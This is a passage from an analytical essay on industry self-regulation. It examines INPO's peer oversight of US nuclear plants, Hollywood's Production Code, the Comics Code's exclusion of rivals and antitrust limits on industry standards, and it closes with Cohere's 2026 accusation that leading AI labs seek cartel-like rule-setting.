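Ellis summarises the industry's improvement on a slide as "63/92, 7/0, 1/6th", without labels. The numbers fit three changes that the National Commission lists. On that reading, reactors went from producing about 63% of their possible output to 92%, and a typical reactor went from seven automatic emergency shutdowns a year to none. The last figure matches a sixfold fall since the 1980s in what the Commission calls "collective radiation accident rates", probably meaning workers' total exposure to radiation, which INPO tracks. Another of Ellis's slides shows that the median plant was able to produce between 90.9% and 92.0% of its maximum output every year from 2007 to 2014.

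Emergency shutdowns are the most useful of these measures for judging safety, because each one means something has gone wrong in a running reactor. Output is a weaker guide, because a reactor can stand idle for lack of customers without being any less safe. Devanney argues that much of the rise in output in the 1980s came from demand catching up with an industry that had built too many plants.

Meltdowns are too rare to settle whether American reactors became safer after Three Mile Island. The reactors had run for about 400 reactor-years before that accident, and they ran for roughly 3,000 more by 2010 without another of its kind. If the risk per reactor-year had stayed constant, a single accident would have had about a one-in-eight chance of falling in the first 400 reactor-years. The record therefore suggests that safety improved, but luck could also explain it.

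INPO's share of the improvement is harder to measure because every nuclear utility joined, leaving no non-members for comparison, and federal regulation became stricter at the same time. The NRC tightened operator training and licensing, required evacuation plans, and stationed at least two inspectors at each site. By the early 1980s it had doubled its inspection hours. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* gives most of the credit to protest and government pressure. It adds that the agency hired 146 inspectors and that penalties became harsher.

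The history of plant maintenance supports this view. In the late 1980s, when INPO was almost a decade old, the NRC welcomed the industry's voluntary efforts on maintenance but judged that the utilities still needed to improve a great deal. It adopted a binding rule in 1991, over the industry's objections.

Later events suggest that INPO deserves more credit. The Nation reports that the NRC's fines and citations had dropped sharply by the late 1990s, after Republicans in Congress threatened the agency's budget. If federal enforcement alone had kept the plants in order, their performance should have slipped. Their output remained high through 2014, although safety margins could have shrunk without reducing output.

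Learning must also explain part of the improvement. Operators gained years of experience, practised on better simulators, and had better estimates of which failures mattered most. According to *Book Review*, a review of NRC historian Thomas Wellock's history *Safe Enough?*, the book credits gradual gains in safety largely to better quantification of risk. But the industry learned partly through INPO, which analysed incidents at each plant and sent warnings to all the others. Nobody had done this before Three Mile Island.

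Changes in ownership came too late to explain the early gains. From the late 1990s, many utilities sold their reactors to companies that sell electricity in competitive markets. These companies earn nothing from an idle reactor, so they have a strong reason to shorten refuelling and prevent breakdowns, which may have raised output in the 2000s. But a consulting firm's 1994 report for the industry already described significant improvements.

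### Rees's argument from shared fate

Rees argues that the industry regulated itself well because its members had become, in the words of the title, hostages of each other. After Three Mile Island, every utility could have lost its licences, its investors and the public's tolerance if another accident had happened anywhere. The utilities had a shared fate, meaning that one firm's failure would bring punishment or lost trust on the whole industry. Rees writes that they mobilised against "a mutual internal threat, unsafe nuclear utilities". He calls the result "communitarian regulation", in which peers press one another to meet common standards.

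Shared fate alone does not make a careless firm careful. As in the ten-firm example, a utility would pay the whole cost of taking more care, while most of the benefit would go to the others. The others therefore have a strong motive to make it spend the money, and INPO gave them the means. They learned from its evaluations which utility was careless, they could press that utility's head in person at the meeting of chief executives, and the insurer could make it expensive to refuse.

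This kind of pressure can work on people who resist a government inspector. One reader of Devanney's newsletter, who had apparently worked at a plant, disliked INPO's inspections as much as the NRC's. But the reader wrote that staff "would bend over backwards to please INPO", while they would fight the NRC when they thought fighting was justified.

Ellis attributes the arrangement to unusual conditions and doubts that other industries can copy it. American utilities mostly served separate regions, so a company lost no customers by helping another run its reactor better. The utilities also used nearly the same technology and had few secrets to protect. Oil companies share the risk of public anger after a spill, but the National Commission noted that they are more varied, use more proprietary technology and might fear antitrust claims if they cooperated. Selling reactors into competitive markets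 makes the nuclear industry a little more like the oil industry.

### The hole at Davis-Besse

In February 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a hole the size of a football in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Corrosion had eaten away about 70 pounds of steel and left a layer of stainless steel three-eighths of an inch thick. If that layer had failed, the reactor could have lost its cooling water.

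About 18 months before Three Mile Island, according to Devanney, Davis-Besse had suffered essentially the same valve failure, and a shift supervisor had worked out the cause in time. In 1985 the plant lost all the water feeding its steam generators, partly because of auxiliary pumps that nobody had tested or maintained. Yet by 2002 the NRC regarded it as a good performer. Walker and Wellock report that the agency had sent its inspectors to plants with more problems and left posts at Davis-Besse unfilled for long periods. The owner's investigation found that managers had focused on production and done the minimum the rules required.

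INPO existed to prevent this attitude. Corrosion on that scale takes years, so INPO's evaluators had probably visited at least once while the hole was growing. They may have missed the signs, or they may have raised concerns that the company ignored, as Philadelphia Electric had done. Either way, pressure from the other utilities did not lead anyone to clean and inspect the lid in time.

One near miss among about a hundred reactors does not refute Rees's claim that INPO had transformed the industry, since he did not claim it could catch everything. It does show a limit of peer pressure, because peers can press a utility only over problems they know about, and a plant with good output and a good reputation attracts little suspicion. By then, 23 years had also passed since fear united the industry in 1979.

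### What INPO keeps secret

INPO does not publish its grades or evaluations. Its officials told the GAO that publication would make plant staff less candid and push utilities to defend themselves. A company that expected press criticism might also aim only to meet the legal requirements, since any shortfall from INPO's higher standard would look like a failure.

INPO's secrecy also affected what the regulator made public. Over two years around 1990, the NRC decided about 12 times not to issue a public safety notice because INPO had already warned the utilities privately. That was a small number compared with the about 90 notices the NRC issued each year, but in those cases people living near the plants might not have known of a possible hazard that the operators knew about. The GAO recommended that the NRC issue such notices regardless of what INPO had sent.

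A leak later gave Critical Mass, an anti-nuclear group founded by Ralph Nader, a rare chance to compare INPO reports from 1992 and 1993 with the NRC's public ones. The Los Angeles Times' *Study Faults NRC on Problems at Nuclear Plants* reported that the NRC had noted fewer than half of the shortcomings that INPO found. INPO had cited 35 problems with the training and qualification of operators, while the NRC had cited 13. The NRC replied that INPO looked at more than safety and would naturally produce a longer list. Even so, the comparison suggests that INPO's evaluators were not covering up for their colleagues, at least in private.

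Secrecy makes INPO's success hard to check. Much of the favourable evidence comes from INPO and people who worked with it, and the Union of Concerned Scientists has questioned whether a body funded by the industry can be impartial. Ellis's slides describe INPO as "not an industry advocate", but Energy Daily's *Industry slams NRC interference, Selin orders IG review* reports that in the 1990s INPO accused NRC staff of intruding on plant management, and that the agency's chairman ordered a review.

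### Whether this was a legislative threat

The nuclear utilities already had a regulator, which could and did close their plants. In 1979 they faced the prospect of further laws, including a moratorium.

INPO did not prevent most of the threatened government measures. The NRC still issued new rules, and President Carter signed stricter safety standards into law. There was no lasting moratorium, but INPO's work cannot have been why the NRC resumed licensing in 1980, because INPO did not begin evaluating plants until about 1981. INPO did replace a little government oversight. In 1982 the NRC cut one type of special inspection from ten a year to between three and six, because INPO was doing similar evaluations.

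In the bargaining models, firms pay for a code only to the extent that it makes a law less likely. The utilities kept paying for INPO long after most of the new rules had passed, and by 2010 its budget was $99 million a year. They could still hope to avoid the law that would follow another meltdown, but only by preventing the meltdown. A token measure like the battery makers' warning label would not have helped them, because another accident would have revived the threat of legislation whatever their code required.

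## Enforcement through control of distribution: Hollywood's Production Code

American utilities owned the insurer that kept them in INPO. Hollywood's biggest studios also controlled their industry's means of enforcement, because they distributed most American films and owned the best cinemas. They adopted a code on sex, crime and religion in 1930 but often evaded it until 1934, when they began using that control to enforce it.

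### Why films were open to censorship

Chicago began censoring films in 1907, and several states followed. In Ohio, distributors had to submit each film to a state board and pay a fee before any cinema could show it, and the board could pass only films it judged "moral, educational or amusing and harmless". The Mutual Film Corporation, a distributor in Detroit, argued that this violated freedom of speech because the state could punish someone for showing an unlawful film but could not require approval in advance.

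In *Mutual Film Corporation v. Industrial Commission of Ohio* (1915), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the argument that the free-speech clause in Ohio's constitution protected films. It called film exhibition "a business pure and simple", closer to the circus than to the press, and considered films "capable of evil", partly because men, women and children watched them together. The ruling left every state and city free to set up a censorship board, and by the 1920s seven states and many cities had one. Maltby, in *The Production Code and the Hays Office*, estimates that the areas under state and local boards brought in more than 60% of the industry's domestic sales.

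The threat of more legislation was unusually credible because several states already had such a law, the Supreme Court had upheld it, and any other legislature could copy it.

### The promises of 1922, 1927 and 1930

In 1922 the major film companies founded a trade association, the Motion Picture Producers and Distributors of America (MPPDA), and promised "the highest possible moral and artistic standards". They hired Will Hays, a Republican politician, to run it. That year Hays led a campaign against a censorship referendum in Massachusetts, which voters rejected by 563,173 to 208,252. According to Koppes's *Show Stoppers*, no state passed a major censorship law after that. Flinders University, which keeps a digital archive of the MPPDA's papers, describes antitrust law as the association's central concern, since such law could force the companies to give up their cinemas.

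In 1927 the MPPDA issued a list of "Don'ts and Be Carefuls", based on what state and foreign censors already cut. Jason Joy, who administered it, could only advise the studios. His best argument was that they would save money by not filming scenes censors would remove.

This argument became stronger when sound arrived, because cutting a scene from an early sound film put the rest out of synchronisation. In 1930 the companies adopted a fuller Production Code, based on a draft by a Jesuit priest, Daniel Lord. It barred any film that would "lower the moral standards of those who see it" or make audiences sympathise with crime or sin. But studios did not have to submit their scripts, and a jury of production heads from the member companies made the final decision on disputed films. Koppes writes that the jury usually sided with the studio, since each juror might later need the others' votes.

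The Depression then made the Code expensive to follow. Weekly attendance fell from about 80 million in 1930 to 55 million in 1933, and Warner Brothers lost $14 million in 1932. A daring film sold tickets for the studio that made it but raised the risk of censorship for every studio. Koppes compares this to the problem any cartel faces, and it is the same free-riding as in the ten-firm example. In September 1932 Joy reported that, of 111 films in production, 24 of the most prominent dealt with illicit sex.

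Some executives were prepared to accept the law. When Hays complained about "sex pictures" that August, Joe Schenck replied that if the association insisted on the Code, producers would abandon it, "even at the expense of having censorship in every State". Schenck may have been bluffing, but a company close to bankruptcy had good reason to care more about immediate ticket sales than about a law that might pass later.

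### What changed in 1934

By the end of 1932, nearly forty religious and educational organisations had called for federal regulation of films. President Roosevelt's New Deal made this more plausible, because the government was now approving codes of fair competition for whole industries. Catholic campaigners hoped to write the Production Code into the film industry's code, so that violations would carry legal penalties. The industry code Roosevelt approved in November 1933 contained only a general pledge to maintain "right moral standards".

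In April 1934 a committee of Catholic bishops announced the Legion of Decency, whose members promised to stay away from indecent films. The cardinal in Philadelphia told Catholics there to boycott the cinema altogether. Maltby cites reports that receipts fell by 40%. Koppes gives a fall of 15% to 20% in neighbourhood cinemas, most of them independent, and doubts that the Church could have kept up a national boycott for long.

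People who wanted the industry to regulate itself helped create the campaign. Maltby shows that Joseph Breen, a Catholic publicist on the MPPDA's own staff, planned it in secret with the trade publisher Martin Quigley and several priests. They wanted to frighten the studios into enforcing the Code without doing them serious financial damage. Philadelphia was chosen because Warner, the most stubborn studio, owned many cinemas there. In Maltby's account, Hays also used the campaign to get stricter enforcement without confronting the studios alone.

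On 13 June the MPPDA's board created the Production Code Administration (PCA) and put Breen in charge. It abolished the jury, so a studio that disagreed with Breen could appeal only to the board in New York. All members agreed not to distribute or release a film without a PCA certificate, which became known as the seal.

At the bishops' request, the board added a $25,000 fine for violations. Maltby calls the fine "window dressing". The association never tried to collect it, and doing so would probably have broken antitrust law.

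### From script to seal

A studio sent each script to the PCA, which had 72 hours to comment. Breen's letters listed whatever broke the Code and anything state or foreign censors were likely to cut. The two sides then bargained, and writers often included lines they expected to lose so they could trade them for others. The advice was formally optional. The PCA's only binding power was to refuse a seal to the finished film, but by then the studio had spent the money to make it, so it had a strong reason to settle objections early.

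The comedy *His Girl Friday* went through this process in August 1939. Breen asked Columbia to remove the word "lousy" and any hint that one character was a prostitute. He also warned that British censors would not accept an insane character, and that the film might offend newspapers. Five days later, Breen met the producer and the director, Howard Hawks. They agreed to make the condemned man "a confused soul" and to cut the drunken reporters. The Code had no rule protecting reporters, but the MPPDA did not want trouble with the press.

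### Why studios needed the seal

Five companies (Paramount, Warner, RKO, Twentieth Century-Fox and Loew's, the parent of MGM) made films, distributed them and owned cinemas. According to Sumner's *United States v. Paramount Pictures, Inc*, they had 17% of American cinemas in the 1940s but took 45% of the box office. They controlled 70% of the first-run cinemas in cities of more than 100,000 people, where new films opened at the highest prices. Koppes estimates that their cinemas could recover half of a film's production cost.

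A studio could have broken its promise and shown an unsealed film in its own cinemas, but it needed the other companies' cinemas to reach the whole country. Warner's cinemas were strongest in Pennsylvania, Loew's in New York and New England, and Paramount's in the Midwest and South. Losing access to the others' cinemas would have cost a studio far more than $25,000. Independent cinemas were not much of an alternative, because they relied on the same companies for most of their films. Under "block booking", they had to buy these films in packages, often before the studio had made them.

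How strictly cinemas refused unsealed films is less certain. Today in Civil Liberties History describes an agreement by the main cinema chains not to show them, while Maltby mentions only the pledge not to distribute or release them. In 1941 the PCA gave Howard Hughes's western *The Outlaw* a seal, on condition that the association approve the advertising. Hughes's company used advertisements that the association had rejected, then sued in 1946 to stop it from withdrawing the seal. The company claimed that more than 90% of cinemas refused unsealed films.

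In *Hughes Tool Co. v. Motion Picture Ass'n of America, Inc.* (1946), a federal district court in New York found no proof of this. Hughes had not shown a single refusal, and many unsealed films were playing around the country. The court also considered the distributors' pledge a reasonable restraint of trade. It was ruling only on a temporary injunction, however, and refusals would have been rare in any case. The encyclopedia entry *Production Code Administration (Hays Office)* reports Hays's estimate that 98% of films distributed in the United States carried the seal by the end of the 1930s. Studios may have obeyed mainly because of what they expected to happen to an unsealed film, and few were willing to test that expectation before the 1950s.

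### The same code in 1930 and 1934

The Code of 1934 was essentially the Code of 1930, and it applied to the same companies through the same trade association. It failed when the threat was weak and there was no sanction, and succeeded once the threat was strong and a sanction was in place. The threat and the sanction changed within weeks of each other, so comparing 1930 with 1934 cannot separate their effects, and the years in between are more informative.

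| Date | Pressure on the studios | Change in enforcement | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1930 | Attacks by the Protestant press and independent cinemas | Code adopted, with optional script review and a jury of producers | Patchy cooperation |
| September 1931 | New local censor boards and calls for a congressional investigation | Script review made compulsory, gangster films banned | Studios turned from crime to sex |
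| March 1933 | Fear of federal intervention during a financial crisis | Companies reaffirmed the Code, with no new penalty | Stricter demands, and several films held back for revision |
| June–July 1934 | Catholic boycott and continued demands for federal regulation | Seal required, jury abolished | Far fewer problem scripts |

In 1933 the studios made many concessions as the threat grew, even though the sanctions had not changed. One studio official noticed that letters that used to "recommend" a change now called the material "inadmissible". Warner had to revise *Baby Face*, and Paramount had to revise *The Story of Temple Drake*. Fox, RKO, Universal and Columbia were already cooperating with Breen by March 1934, before the bishops announced the Legion, but Warner gave in only after the boycott.

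The sanction probably did more to make compliance last. Most of the public alarm had faded by the end of 1934, yet the studios went on submitting films to the PCA for decades. Compliance had also become easier. Audiences were returning, and the success of *Little Women* and Shirley Temple showed that wholesome films could make money. Breen was better than his predecessor at finding changes that would save a film.

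The contrast between the two years is partly a product of publicity. Maltby argues that the industry exaggerated its earlier failures to make the reform of 1934 look more impressive. Film historians then based their picture of a lawless early Hollywood on about 25 films, roughly 1% of the output of those years. Even the weak Code had cut censors' deletions by 30% to 50% by the end of 1931.

A later legal threat made the PCA more lenient, even though the studios still controlled the seal and the cinemas. In 1938 the Justice Department brought an antitrust suit against the major companies, alleging among other things that they used the Code to censor the whole industry. The MPPDA responded by confining the PCA more closely to the Code's own rules, and PCA staff became more cautious about discouraging political films such as *Confessions of a Nazi Spy*.

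The Code helped to avert federal censorship. *Investigation of concentration of economic power* (1940), a series of studies for Congress, credits the 1934 reform with defeating an attempt to write censorship into law. The state censorship boards remained, so films now had to satisfy both the boards and the Code. In Maltby's view, the companies cared more about keeping block booking and their cinemas, and reforming film content was a small concession that helped protect them. If so, the law they feared would have hurt them much more than censorship, and they had reason to concede a lot to avoid it. The Senate passed a bill against block booking in 1938 and again in 1940, but it never became law.

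### How the Code lost its force

The antitrust suit eventually took away the studios' cinemas. Time's *Divorce Denied* reported that a lower court had thought forced sales too drastic, but the Supreme Court sent the case back in *United States v. Paramount Pictures, Inc* (1948). Paramount agreed in 1949 to split off all its American cinemas, and a judgment of the U.S. District Court, S.D. New York (1950), ordered other integrated companies to do the same. The studios kept their distribution businesses, but the Code lost its strongest means of enforcement because the owner of a city's best cinema no longer had a studio's interest in protecting it.

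The threat of censorship then weakened. New York had withdrawn the licence for *The Miracle*, an Italian film about a woman who believes her son is Christ, because it considered the film "sacrilegious". The distributor sued, and in *Joseph Burstyn, Inc. v. Wilson* (1952) the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the constitutional guarantee of free speech covers films and that the state could not ban one for sacrilege. Legislatures could no longer rely on *Mutual*, although the Court did not abolish censorship boards or guarantee a right to show any film anywhere. The major studios had never brought such a challenge themselves. Koppes suggests they had little wish to, because the threat of censorship gave them a reason to keep one another in line.

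In 1953 the director Otto Preminger released a mildly risqué comedy, *The Moon Is Blue*, after the PCA refused it a seal. He used independent distributors and made a profit, which ended the belief that a film needed the seal to succeed. By the mid-1950s weekly attendance had halved as people turned to television and other entertainment. The Code survived in weakened form until the industry replaced it with age ratings in 1968.

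### What the Code suppressed

Nobody showed that the films the Code changed would otherwise have harmed anyone. The Payne Fund studies, the main research of the time on films and children, found that films mostly reinforced values their viewers already held, although a popular book based on the studies was far more alarming. It is easier to document the films that audiences lost or had to wait for. The PCA blocked MGM's plan to film *The Postman Always Rings Twice*, and according to *Time* the studio had to wait 12 years to make it. The PCA also kept many older films off the market by refusing them seals when studios tried to re-release them.

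Breen's office extended its control into politics. It objected to stories with a villainous senator or dishonest police, and to any that attacked bankers, lawyers or doctors as a class. For *Winterset*, Breen suggested replacing the word "capitalist" with "lunatic". The office also changed stories about women. The heroine of Sinclair Lewis's novel *Ann Vickers* defied convention, and in 1933 Breen made RKO alter the plot so much that the film contradicted itself. Some historians, however, argue that censorship made films subtler. Koppes notes that Hollywood's most admired period coincided with the Code, and Maltby notes that most critics preferred *His Girl Friday* to the franker film it remade.

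Few of the people affected had any say in the rules. Catholics had helped write the Code, a fact the companies kept secret. Protestant critics later complained that it focused on sex and ignored poverty and entrenched privilege. Independent cinema owners lost customers in the Philadelphia boycott, although block booking gave them little choice over what they showed. White Southern audiences had particular influence on how films portrayed race, according to Koppes, while Black audiences had to sit in the balcony or go to segregated cinemas. Adults who wanted films for adults also lost out. British cinemas restricted some films to adults, but the American studios wanted to sell every film to the largest possible audience, so they made them all acceptable for children.

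## Codes that shut out competitors: the Comics Code and barriers to entry

In 1954 American comic-book publishers copied Hollywood's method by hiring a censor and giving approved work a seal. The big film studios had mostly used their seal to discipline one another, but the comics seal also helped to drive out a competitor. A code that does this can be profitable for the firms that wrote it even if it doesn't protect anyone.

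### Wertham and the Senate

Comic books cost ten cents, and children bought most of them. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Comic Books and Juvenile Delinquency* (1955) estimated that monthly circulation rose from about 17 million copies in 1940 to 68 million in 1953. By the spring of 1954, crime and horror made up about a fifth of the output.

The best-known critic of comics was Fredric Wertham, a New York psychiatrist who believed they led children to imitate crimes and hardened them to violence. According to Nyberg, a historian of the Comics Code, Wertham campaigned for a ban on sales to children, and wrote *Seduction of the Innocent* (1954) because the results discouraged him. David Hajdu, who wrote a book about the scare, said in WNYC Studios' *Comics on the Stand* that cities and states had nevertheless passed more than 100 measures against comics by the early 1950s.

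A Senate subcommittee on juvenile delinquency held hearings in New York in April and June 1954. *The Senate Comic Book Hearings of 1954* (Hastings, 2022) quotes Wertham's testimony that "Hitler was a beginner compared to the comic-book industry", and notes that most other experts did not blame comics for delinquency. EC Comics publisher William Gaines told the senators that a cover showing a woman's severed head was in good taste for a horror comic. The exchange made the front page of the *New York Times*.

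The federal threat was vague. The senators said from the start, and again in their report of March 1955, that they did not want censorship. But they warned that if the industry's effort failed, the country would find "other ways and means" to protect children. State legislatures were a more immediate threat to publishers.

### The first code and the second

Publishers had already tried a code in 1948, when 12 of them formed an association with a six-point code and a seal. These 12 produced only a third of the country's comics. Dell, a large publisher of children's comics, stayed out. Its vice president, Helen Meyer, told the senators that crime publishers would have used Dell as an "umbrella", because parents would see the same seal on both kinds of comic. This is a form of free-riding on a competitor's reputation. Members soon began to leave, and by 1950 the association had stopped reviewing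 comics, though some publishers kept printing its seal.

After the 1954 hearings, Gaines invited other publishers to a meeting, hoping they would pay for research on delinquency and resist legislation together. Instead, according to *'Operation Clean-Up' and After* (2013), a history of the campaign, the nine publishers present first voted to ban the words "crime", "horror" and "terror" from titles. The ban would have ended Gaines's best-selling comics, and he walked out.

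In September, publishers announced the Comics Magazine Association of America, with John Goldwater, the co-publisher of Archie Comics, as president. By December, 28 of the 31 publishers had joined. The other three were Dell, EC and Gilberton, which published *Classics Illustrated*.

The association hired Charles Murphy, a New York magistrate, to run its Comics Code Authority. Murphy and five reviewers checked the original artwork of each comic against 41 rules before it went to the printer, and later compared the approved pages with the printed issue. By late December they had rejected 126 stories and ordered changes to 5,656 drawings, often to make women less curvaceous. The code banned vampires, werewolves, torture, and disrespectful portrayals of police, judges and government officials. According to Nyberg, the reviewers also removed slang.

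### Why EC needed the seal and Dell did not

Thirteen national distributors handled the country's comics through about 950 independent wholesalers and 400 branches of one distributor, American News. Goldwater said that distributors, several of which belonged to his association, would not block comics without the code's seal because that might be illegal. But Nyberg writes that in practice the wholesalers became the code's "enforcement arm". They handled only approved comics, apart from those of Dell and *Classics Illustrated*.

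Many wholesalers refused Gaines's EC comics soon after the hearings, before the code existed. In September he cancelled his crime and horror titles and announced a "clean, clean line", but wholesalers would not take the new comics without a seal. He joined the association around the end of 1954, saying that he "had to choose between closing our offices" and joining a censorship body.

Gaines's comics remained hard to sell even with the seal. He also fought with Murphy over their content. By Gaines's account, Murphy rejected a story that showed sweat on a Black astronaut's face, citing the rule against ridiculing any race, and backed down when Gaines threatened to sue. Gaines resigned in October 1955 and gave up comic books for *Mad*, which he had turned into a magazine that the code did not cover.

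Dell could refuse to join because wholesalers could not easily do without it. In 1953 it sold 435 million comics, more than a third of the industry's sales even on high estimates of the total. When people began to suspect any comic without a seal, Dell printed its own "Pledge to Parents". The seal could work without Dell because it depended on wholesalers rather than parents. Wholesalers knew the difference between Dell and EC, and they could enforce the code against publishers that had less bargaining power than they did. The senators had expected a seal to fail if large, respectable publishers did not use it, because the public would learn to ignore it.

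The seal was a poor guide for parents. In 1956 a citizens' committee in Cincinnati found something objectionable in 105 of the 203 sealed comics it reviewed, but in only 10 of the 65 unsealed ones. Most of the unsealed comics probably came from Dell and Gilberton, since few other publishers could get comics onto newsstands without the seal.

### How much of the collapse the code caused

Historians agree that the industry shrank but not by how much. Hajdu says the number of titles fell from almost 650 in 1954 to about 250 in 1956. *'Operation Clean-Up' and After* gives a much smaller drop, from 364 in July 1954 to 293 in May 1956. The figures are probably based on different ways of counting, since many comics appeared irregularly or only once. Sales also fell, from an estimated high of 90 million copies a month in 1953 to about 40 million at the end of 1955.

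Coville (2008), in *Newsstand Period 1922–1955*, counts at least 13 publishers that went out of business by 1958. According to *American Comic Book Chronicles*, only six major publishers remained by the late 1950s, and no publisher that started a comics line in the 1950s kept it going to the end of the decade. A Crisis of Innocence's *Comics Graveyard* cites Hajdu's list of some 896 artists, writers and others who never worked in comics again.

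The code was only one cause. Coville mentions television and readers' lack of interest in the tamer titles, but gives most attention to distribution. American News handled about 300 comic titles and owned the largest chain of newsstands. The Justice Department had brought an antitrust case against it. Coville dates the company's withdrawal from national distribution to 1955, although it did not close its wholesale magazine business until 1957. Publishers that relied on American News had to find another distributor, and distributors wanted only the most popular titles.

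The publishers that survived had advantages against both the code and the distribution crisis. The companies now known as Marvel and DC owned distributors, while Archie and Harvey published comics that parents were unlikely to object to. This makes the effects of the code and the crisis hard to separate. The code's effect is clearest at the start, when Murphy made cancelling all horror comics a condition of taking the job and publishers dropped 35 titles before there were any written rules.

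The code came too late to stop state laws. By July 1955, 13 states had banned crime, horror or sex comics or allowed their sale only to adults. New York's legislature passed a bill that would make it a crime to use "horror" or "terror" in a comic's title, which the code already prohibited. The Senate subcommittee did not call for federal censorship, but it had said before the code existed that it had no such plan.

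Nobody showed that the code reduced delinquency, and the evidence that comics caused it has since weakened. Carol Tilley, who taught library science at the University of Illinois, compared Wertham's book with his case notes after the Library of Congress opened them to researchers in 2010. According to the University of Illinois News Bureau's *BAM! WAP! KA-POW!*, she found that Wertham linked one boy's sexual abuse of another to *Batman*, but left out that the boy preferred *Superman* and war comics and that the other boy had previously assaulted him. Wertham also presented the words of one 15-year-old as if they came from five different boys. SF Encyclopedia's *Wertham, Fredric* quotes Tilley's conclusion that he "manipulated, overstated, compromised, and fabricated evidence". Her findings do not prove that horror comics were harmless, but they weaken the most influential case against them.

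The code lasted as long as publishers needed the wholesalers. The publishers relaxed it in 1971, after Marvel asked to publish a *Spider-Man* story about drug abuse. Specialist distributors then began to supply comic shops directly, and these shops would stock comics without the code's seal. New publishers could now sell to adults without following the code, and the code's members created separate lines to do the same. Marvel left in 2001. DC and Archie, the last two publishers to use the seal, dropped it in 2011.

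### When a code raises rivals' costs

Economists call a strategy "raising rivals' costs" when a firm gains by making its competitors' business more expensive. An industry code can do this if compliance is a fixed cost, about the same for every firm, because a small firm then pays more for each sale. A code can also do this if established firms write the rules, since they can restrict what their competitors sell and leave their own products alone. The danger is greatest when firms need a seal to reach the market, because a firm that thinks the rules are unfair cannot ignore them and let customers decide.

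Suppose a large firm sells 10 million units a year and a small firm sells 200,000, each at a profit of $1 a unit. A code requires each firm to pay for a $300,000 audit every year. The audit costs the large firm 3 cents a unit and leaves it a profit of $9.7 million. It costs the small firm $1.50 a unit, so the small firm loses $100,000 a year and eventually closes.

The large firm now spends $300,000 a year to remove a competitor that was earning only $200,000. Even if it wins all the small firm's customers, it is worse off than before the code. It gains only if it can then raise its price enough to cover the difference, or if the audit closes several small firms and the large firm takes over more than 300,000 units of their sales. Large firms are therefore more likely to profit from a burdensome code if they have many small competitors or if customers have few alternatives.

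Funding the audits through a levy on sales would keep the small firm in business. The levy would need to raise $600,000 for both audits, or about 6 cents a unit. The small firm would pay about $12,000 and the large one about $588,000. If the large firm objects, it may want to be rid of a competitor, or it may not want to pay for another firm's audit.

The cost of review probably did EC little harm. Time's *Horror on the Newsstands* reported that Murphy's office had a budget of $100,000 a year. That comes to less than $4,000 for each of the 28 members, in an industry that took in about $90 million a year. EC's problem was that its competitors wrote the rules and that it needed the wholesalers to reach newsstands.

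### When the loss of competition is worth it

A code that drives out small firms may still be worth having. Some firms can compete only because they save money on safety, and a good safety rule will put them out of business. INPO, the nuclear operators' institute, could hardly have held a small utility to a lower standard, since a meltdown at its one reactor would have harmed the whole industry.

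Minow and Minow (2023), in *Social Media Companies Should Pursue Serious Self-Supervision — Soon*, accept that self-regulation tends to favour established companies over newcomers. They think it can still be worthwhile because it draws on the companies' knowledge and is more likely to happen than a federal law. Newton Minow had chaired the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American broadcasting.

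Evidence can help show whether a code mainly protects the public or the firms that wrote it. If it protects the public, its rules should address the harm that caused the alarm, and the firms it excludes should have worse records than those that remain. The harm should fall once the code is in force, and newcomers that meet the standard should be able to enter. It also matters whether the firms that wrote the rules gave up profitable business of their own, and whether they rejected a cheaper rule that would have worked as well. If prices rise and newcomers disappear while the harm stays the same, the code has probably served the firms that wrote it.

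The Comics Code does poorly on most of these tests. Its rules about slang and respect for judges had little to do with delinquency. Wholesalers accepted Dell's comics without a seal but refused EC's new line, even after EC had given up horror. But other publishers also lost money by cancelling horror titles, and the nine who voted against Gaines may have cared less about his market share than about getting rid of the comics that had caused the outcry.

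The senators also argued that it would be wrong to postpone all precautions until research had established exactly how comics affected children. This argument is reasonable when the possible harm is severe and the precaution is easy to reverse. But publishers did not relax the ban on horror until 1971, long after the scare had passed.

### What American antitrust law allows

Antitrust law lets competitors agree on standards but limits how they may write and enforce them. In *Fashion Originators' Guild of America v. Federal Trade Commission* (1941), the Supreme Court ruled against a guild of dress manufacturers who refused to sell to shops that stocked copies of their designs. The guild inspected the shops and held hearings for those it accused. The Court called it "an extra-governmental agency" and said the boycott would have been unlawful even if copying had been illegal, because competitors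 may not enforce the law themselves.

On this reasoning, an agreement between publishers and wholesalers to refuse unsealed comics would have been legally risky, which may be why Goldwater denied there was one. But each wholesaler was free to drop EC on its own for fear of angry parents. Courts have become less strict about boycotts since 1941. In 1985 the Supreme Court held that a group's decision to expel a member is not automatically illegal unless the group has market power or controls something competitors need.

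The television broadcasters' code shows that a popular rule can still be illegal. The code limited the minutes of advertising in each hour, and the Justice Department sued, arguing that this restricted the supply of advertising time. In 1982 a federal court in Washington struck down a related rule that barred advertisers from promoting two or more products in a commercial shorter than a minute, which made some of them buy more time than they wanted. The court left the limits on advertising minutes for a trial, but the broadcasters settled and gave up the code. Minow and Minow regret this outcome, which they say discouraged broadcasters from regulating themselves and allowed some advertisements that the code would have kept off the air.

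*Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988) concerned how an industry writes its standards. A private association publishes a model electrical code that many states and cities adopt as law. Indian Head wanted the code to approve its plastic conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires, and the association's expert panel agreed. Makers of steel conduit then recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal at its annual meeting, and the proposal lost 394 to 390. The steel makers had followed the association's rules, but the Supreme Court upheld a verdict against Allied Tube, the largest steel producer involved. The Court accepted that private standards can benefit the public if they rest on expert judgment and the process keeps members with an economic interest from biasing the result.

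American antitrust agencies reopened the question of collaboration among competitors with a public inquiry on 23 February 2026. The Mercatus Center, a research centre that favours free markets, argued in reply that such collaborations can be useful in AI and other fast-changing industries, and that the agencies should ask whether a collaboration is likely to restrict output, coordinate prices, exclude rivals or suppress innovation.

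### Cohere's charge against the leading AI labs

On 13 September 2026, Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel". Gomez wrote in Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?* that the labs wanted an exception to competition rules so that they could "dictate the terms for everyone else". He agreed that AI needs guardrails but objected to a few Silicon Valley companies writing them. Zack Kass, a former OpenAI executive, made a similar complaint in Information Age's *AI giants 'want cartel-like policy', former OpenAI exec says* (2026).

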